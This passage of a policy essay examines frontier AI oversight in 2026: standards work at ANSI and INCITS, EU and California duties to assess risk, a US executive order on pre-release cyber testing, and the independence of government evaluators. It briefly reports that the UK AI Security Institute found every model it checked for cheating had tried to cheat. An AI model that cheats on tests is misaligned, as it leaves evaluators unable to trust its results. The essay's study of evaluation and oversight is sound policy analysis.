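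*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), announced a US project of this kind on 16 June. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), one of the standards-writing organisations that ANSI accredits, is running the project, titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The standard will cover every stage of managing risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's examples of these risks, cyber and biological threats, are also on the Frontier Model Forum's list.

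Rohit Israni, who runs CertientAI, chairs the AI committee at INCITS. ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part, but did not name the project's members or give a timetable in its announcement. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum has promoted the project, and ANSI planned for him to lead a panel on it in July with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The project still seems to be at an early stage. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a draft had reached a vote.

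NIST staff can contribute expertise to the project, but the agency does not run it. NIST usually influences standards by supplying text and methods to private bodies, as its consortium does with "zero drafts". The agency has said that it has also long tried to get its general framework for managing AI risks into international standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes are well placed for this work because they combine technical skill with the authority to bring people together and represent their country abroad.

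Companies are trying to influence NIST's drafts too. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum responded to an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. It asked NIST to say more about how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models, and argued that frontier frameworks often involve far more sophisticated threat modelling than risk management for other kinds of AI. The argument has some merit, since a test for a program that reads X-rays can start from one known use. But if the drafters base the standard on the companies' frameworks, they may also copy the weak search for unknown risks that SaferAI found in them.

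ISO/IEC 23894, an older standard, gives guidance on managing AI risks. Any organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances, but a developer of frontier models may want more specific help. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo written after a meeting of researchers and standards experts, compares company frameworks with international standards and suggests that each could strengthen the other. The frameworks contribute specific tools, such as capability thresholds and rules about when to run an evaluation, and established standards can add a general process for identifying, recording and reviewing risks.

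The main difficulty is that AI capabilities can change substantially while a committee writes a standard. If the INCITS standard takes two years, which would not be unusual, the cyber tasks that frontier models can handle would become roughly 34 times as long in that time, at the doubling rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026. A fixed list of hazards could be badly out of date by publication. A method for finding hazards would last longer, particularly if it specified when companies should repeat the search. The director of the UK institute made a related point in March 2025, saying that people shouldn't expect mature standards for today's AI while developers are looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

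A large developer can afford to send an employee to two years of standards meetings, but a small charity that studies discrimination probably can't. If mostly companies attend, their short list of severe risks could become the standard without anyone having argued for a longer one.

The committee's choices could also affect government requirements. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and advises governments to build on standards and practices already emerging in industry. Microsoft would leave final authority over requirements with governments, but officials who are short of time may adopt most of an existing standard, including its choice of hazards.

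### What follows from ignoring each kind of document

People often use "guidance" and "standards" interchangeably, but a company faces different consequences for ignoring them.

| Form | Who writes it | Example | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A public body, often after a consultation | NIST's draft on misuse | No penalty, though customers or officials may ask why |
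| Code of practice | In the EU's case, independent experts, with comments from companies and civil society | The EU's Code for general-purpose AI | The company has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act |
| Consensus standard | A committee of interested organisations | The INCITS project | Nothing, unless a law or a contract requires the standard |
| Certification | An independent certifier, using criteria that others have usually written | A proposed British scheme for AI testing companies | No certificate, and perhaps fewer customers |

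Guidance from one body can feed into later guidance, standards and government requirements. According to the AI Security Institute, the International Network's July guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on automated testing. A standards committee could adopt parts of either document, and a government could then require the resulting standard in its contracts. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the European Code hoped it would develop in a similar way, and described it in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a possible "starting point for global standards".

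A company can get certified to a standard such as ISO 42001 by showing an auditor that it has a suitable system for managing AI. Certification can sound more reassuring than it is, because the auditor doesn't test whether the company's latest model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack into a water utility.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI help set requirements for companies that evaluate AI for uses such as critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the companies that meet them. The government would first have to widen UK AISI's remit. A water utility whose staff knew little about AI could then choose a tester from a list of certified companies. But a certified tester could still test well for the wrong hazard, so the requirements would need to cover how testers decide which hazards to look for.

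## How voluntary is the cooperation, and how independent are the evaluators?

Neither certified testers nor government institutes can test a model that the developer won't hand over. Suppose the coding company decides that outside testing would take too long and withholds its new model until launch day. Officials' options then depend on where the company does business.

| | Must the company look for hazards? | Can officials demand the model? | What can happen if it refuses? |
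|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | No | It loses the institute's advice and some goodwill |
| EU | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, since August 2026 | Fines, and limits on selling the model |
| California | It must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, and then do what it published | No | Nothing for the refusal itself, but fines for breaking its own framework or the publishing and reporting duties |
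| US federal government | No general duty | No testing body has this power | Officially nothing |

### Duties to look and duties to tell

No AI law in the UK requires a company to look for hazards or to show its models to anyone. UK AISI can test released models as any customer could, and download open-weight ones. But it depends on companies' goodwill for early access, versions with the safeguards off, and answers from the people who built the models. When it lost some of that access for at least 17 days in autumn 2026, it had no legal remedy.

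Relying on goodwill could also make the institute less critical, since its evaluators need a company's cooperation to test the next model. There is little public evidence of this. In July the institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. By late September it was testing another OpenAI model, and it again published an unflattering result. But outsiders wouldn't know if staff had toned down a report or decided not to propose a test.

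The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks and their sources, and report serious incidents. A company can comply by following the Code of Practice, which requires it to assess four specified risks and search for others, or by satisfying the AI Office in some other way. Either way, a company that never looks for risks breaks the law, even if nothing goes wrong.

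The Commission can demand documents such as a company's risk register, but it can't learn from them about hazards that nobody wrote down. To find those hazards, its staff would have to test the model themselves or hire experts to do it, and the AI Office has only a few dozen people for that work.

California took a lighter approach in SB 53, which it passed in 2025. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

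In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later laws. According to the study, New York and Illinois have passed or proposed similar laws, but California still has to settle basic questions, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

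The level of detail matters a lot because a company is unlikely to violate a framework that promises little. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded were weakest on searching for unknown risks. Under SB 53, a company can hardly violate a method for this search if it hasn't published one.

A duty to disclose known risks can discourage companies from looking for them. Suppose the coding company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a test for manipulation would reveal a problem, and that fixing it would delay the release at a cost of $40 million (both figures are invented). Running the test would cost the company $4 million on average, plus the price of the test. Skipping it would cost nothing unless someone else found the problem first. If the company only has to report what it knows, it therefore has a financial incentive not to test. The European duty to look for risks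 partly corrects this, because failing to look is also a violation.

### The June 2026 executive order

No US federal law creates either duty for frontier models in general. The government's main instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to set up a way of testing the most capable models before release.

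First, officials had to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached it. Second, they had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
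- help the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch. If the coding company planned to release its model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September.

The order covers only hacking risks, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a virus would not be a covered model. CAISI could still test for this under its own agreements with developers, but the order gives it no role by name. Its parent agency, NIST, is consulted on the design of the process, but is not among the offices the order lists for the NSA's director to consult when deciding whether a particular model qualifies.

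The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form, but pointed to the institutions it creates, including a government-managed review window.

### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI

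Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

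On 26 June, while those controls were in force, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

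The government then began to choose who could use the newest models early, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC reported this in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't give approvals for private companies' releases.

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and discussed it with executives on 4 August. People familiar with the framework described some of its contents to the Wall Street Journal. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, so American open-weight models are exempt. The framework probably covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,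 but SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

The exemption for open models is odd in terms of risk. Nobody can recall an open model once a hazard turns up, so testing before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones. The exemption does less harm while American open models are weaker than the best closed ones. It also spares smaller developers a burden, since they may have no staff for a classified review.

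CBS News found in September that the framework had not been published. It was still secret in November, when The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps now add up to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. Such a system needs a standard, an official who decides whether an applicant has met it, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. In his account, the standard is secret, the administration decides who has met it, and the export controls on Anthropic showed every other developer what the penalty might be.

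The disclaimer doesn't answer this argument, because it applies only to the order's section on frontier models. A later section preserves the powers departments already have by law, and the Commerce Department already controlled exports. So the government can accurately say that the order creates no licence while another part of the government uses a different law to take a model off the market.

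Just Security, a legal and policy website, made a related point in favour of the government's account. It argued that a mandatory permit would need authority from Congress, which the order doesn't invoke, and that courts would quickly stop a permit that lacked it. This gives companies some protection against a formal licence but much less against an informal request, because a company that agrees to delay its model has nothing to challenge in court.

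Still, the evidence for coercion is limited to one use of force and one request. OpenAI may have thought a limited release was sensible, or may have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. No developer is publicly known to have refused to submit a model under the August framework and suffered for it. A licence also normally applies to everyone who sells the product, whereas this system may leave out two of the largest American developers.

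Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern afterwards. This shows that companies are under pressure to take part, but some of that pressure would exist with any well-known voluntary test. For example, a car maker that declined a free government crash test would also struggle to defend itself in court after a crash.

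On balance, "licensing" fairly describes how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, but not how it treated the industry as a whole. For the companies it covers, the system is in some ways worse than ordinary licensing, where applicants can read the criteria, know when to expect an answer, and can appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the new arrangement to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, including a failure to hire the necessary experts.

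Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell whether the government acted against Mythos for security reasons or in retaliation. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. His employer is a left-leaning think tank that expects the worst of this administration, and his most alarming example, in which only one political party gets early access to a model before an election, is hypothetical. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from both left and right wanted the framework published.

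Stan also said that large companies gain from the secrecy because they have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. A small company with a promising coding model may not know whether its model is covered or which abilities the government wants to measure. It can ask only once it knows enough to do so, and by then it may have spent its testing budget on something else.

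In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) raised the further question of whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

### Who does CAISSI answer to?

CAISI's staff are supposed to be the technical experts, but the centre has had an unsettled year. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. A successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November.

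Press accounts suggest that the centre's officials have also begun to answer to the White House, though the accounts rely on unnamed people and differ in detail. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

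Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. This could happen without anyone ordering it. Suppose the centre's evaluators found that the coding company's model could break into water networks, the same week the president planned to praise the company. They might report the finding to their superiors and get no reply. After two or three such cases, they could learn to spend their time on other hazards.

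Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request to keep new models from the British institute. If the reports are right, he influences what American evaluators do and has also tried to decide when foreign evaluators may check the same models.

Others see an advantage in the move because, quite plausibly, it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has $10 million a year, sits inside a standards agency and has little power to stop anyone, and the June order barely involves it. If its evaluators work near the people who decide on releases, a worrying result may reach those people in a day instead of a month. A White House official who spoke to The Information raised coordination problems, which the move might reduce. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request serves OpenAI's interests, since it would like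 a single federal tester, but it also suggests that at least one developer finds the tests useful.

Both accounts can be true, because an evaluator can have influence without being independent. It can be useful to a president as an adviser without publishing anything, but the public can trust it only if it is able to publish results the president would prefer to keep quiet. The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data, so that buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer or the government of the day.

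By that measure the centre has gone backwards. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It has still published some work, including the evaluation of GLM-5.3 and the draft guidance on uplift. But the public doesn't get recent findings about American models, which companies and the White House would have the most reason to hold back. The security concerns discussed earlier could also explain the gap, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help attackers.

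No government evaluator is entirely free of politics. UK AISI is part of a department that is also trying to attract AI investment, and the AI Office is part of a Commission that is trying to build up a European industry. The AI Office's evaluators have legal duties, so a commissioner who wanted them to ignore a hazard would have to ask them to neglect one. UK AISI has no such protection, but because it has a long public record, people would easily notice if it suddenly stopped publishing.

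### What the proposed remedies would cost

The reform with the fewest drawbacks is to publish the August framework. Several senators have already asked the administration for information about it. Officials could keep the test questions and the exact threshold classified while publishing who decides, how long they may take and how a company can object. This would cause almost no delay and reveal only a little of what is now secret. It might also make companies more candid, because people are more willing to report a problem when they know what will happen next.

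Conner wants Congress to go further by requiring the government to disclose any restriction on a model and letting courts review it. Courts could deter retaliation, but they are slow. GPT-5.6 spent twelve days in limited release, and a judge would have struggled to schedule a hearing in that time.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu argues that the June order also leaves nobody outside the NSA able to catch an error, because the agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure rooms and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still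 make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The plan would do little harm to secrecy, since the assessors already handle classified work, and would do little to make companies less candid, since the assessors would not publish what companies tell them. The main drawback is delay, as Liu acknowledges. If the assessors took one week of a 30-day window, the evaluators would lose almost a quarter of their time.

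The larger problem is that the plan makes the assessors independent of companies but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them. An engineer at such a centre may well tell the NSA that its test has a technical flaw, but the centre would find it harder to say publicly that the White House had ignored a finding. The published criteria for trusted partners are the better part of the proposal, because they would let anyone see whether an unqualified but well-connected company had got early access.

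On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary openness goes. Three weeks later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released six principles for legislation covering catastrophic risks and other harms (*Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Roll Call described federal testing as central to the plan (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

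In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), and the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The timetable is fast, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions. Audits would be more independent if a public body assigned the auditor and the company only paid.

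Any compulsory audit would also change how companies communicate with evaluators. At present, an engineer might tell UK AISI in casual conversation that the team is nervous about a model's behaviour on long tasks. If the evaluator can report a violation, the company's lawyers may want to be at the meeting. Evaluators would gain access to every company, including those that now refuse, but lose some of the informal hints that help them decide where to look.

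*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would treat AI more like nuclear material and dangerous germs. NIST, the energy department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common scale of hazard levels and on the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and buildings, as they do at big banks and nuclear plants.

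A shared scale would solve a problem, since companies now define their own thresholds, often in terms that nobody can measure. It would also bring the weapons experts and the measurement experts together. But the comparison with nuclear material is imperfect. Officials can sort a nuclear site largely by the type and amount of radioactive material it holds, while the danger of the coding model also depends on whether it has internet access. A scale for AI would have to rate a model together with its tools and safeguards, and examiners would have to rate it again whenever those changed.

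This would require a moderate amount of secrecy. The agencies could publish the levels but would probably keep some of the tests classified, so companies would know the rules but not all the questions. A short official list also carries the danger described earlier, that nobody looks for risks outside it, and this list omits manipulation and discrimination.

Examiners working inside the companies would do more for hazard identification than any other part of the proposal. They could notice a server that connects to the internet, or a safety team that lacks the authority to order a shutdown, which no test of the finished model would reveal. They would also depend less on the companies' candour, because they could see for themselves. Resident inspectors tend to adopt the outlook of the people they work alongside. Rotating them between companies every year or two would help, and would also let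 them carry general lessons about hazards between developers, if the confidentiality rules allowed it.

**Bills in Congress.** By early December, members of Congress had turned some of these ideas into bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

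| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Standards set by government, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

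MONITOR would turn the informal system of summer 2026 into an open licensing system. Companies would at least know the rules, but harmless models would have to wait for approval along with dangerous ones. FRONTIER would take the least time and depend the most on companies' willingness to cooperate. SAFE would give evaluators the most access, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks that models can do reliably would become about 14 times as long in that period. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

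That emergency power would belong to a politician whose department used export controls against Anthropic in June. The bill would give such actions a clearer legal basis, but it wouldn't by itself make them less political. That would require protections for the evaluators, such as a fixed term for the director and the right to publish a summary of each finding after a set delay.

The liability rules may affect candour more than the testing rules do. The unsigned proposal would penalise defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly disregard warning signs. That is reasonable, but it makes a written warning a legal risk for the company that holds it. The coding company's risk register records that nobody tested whether the model could persuade water company staff to reveal their passwords. After an attack, a lawyer could cite this entry as proof of recklessness, while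 a competitor that never considered the risk would have no such record. SAFE would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability doesn't depend on what the developer knew, the competitor gains nothing from its ignorance, and the coding company has a good reason to run the test.
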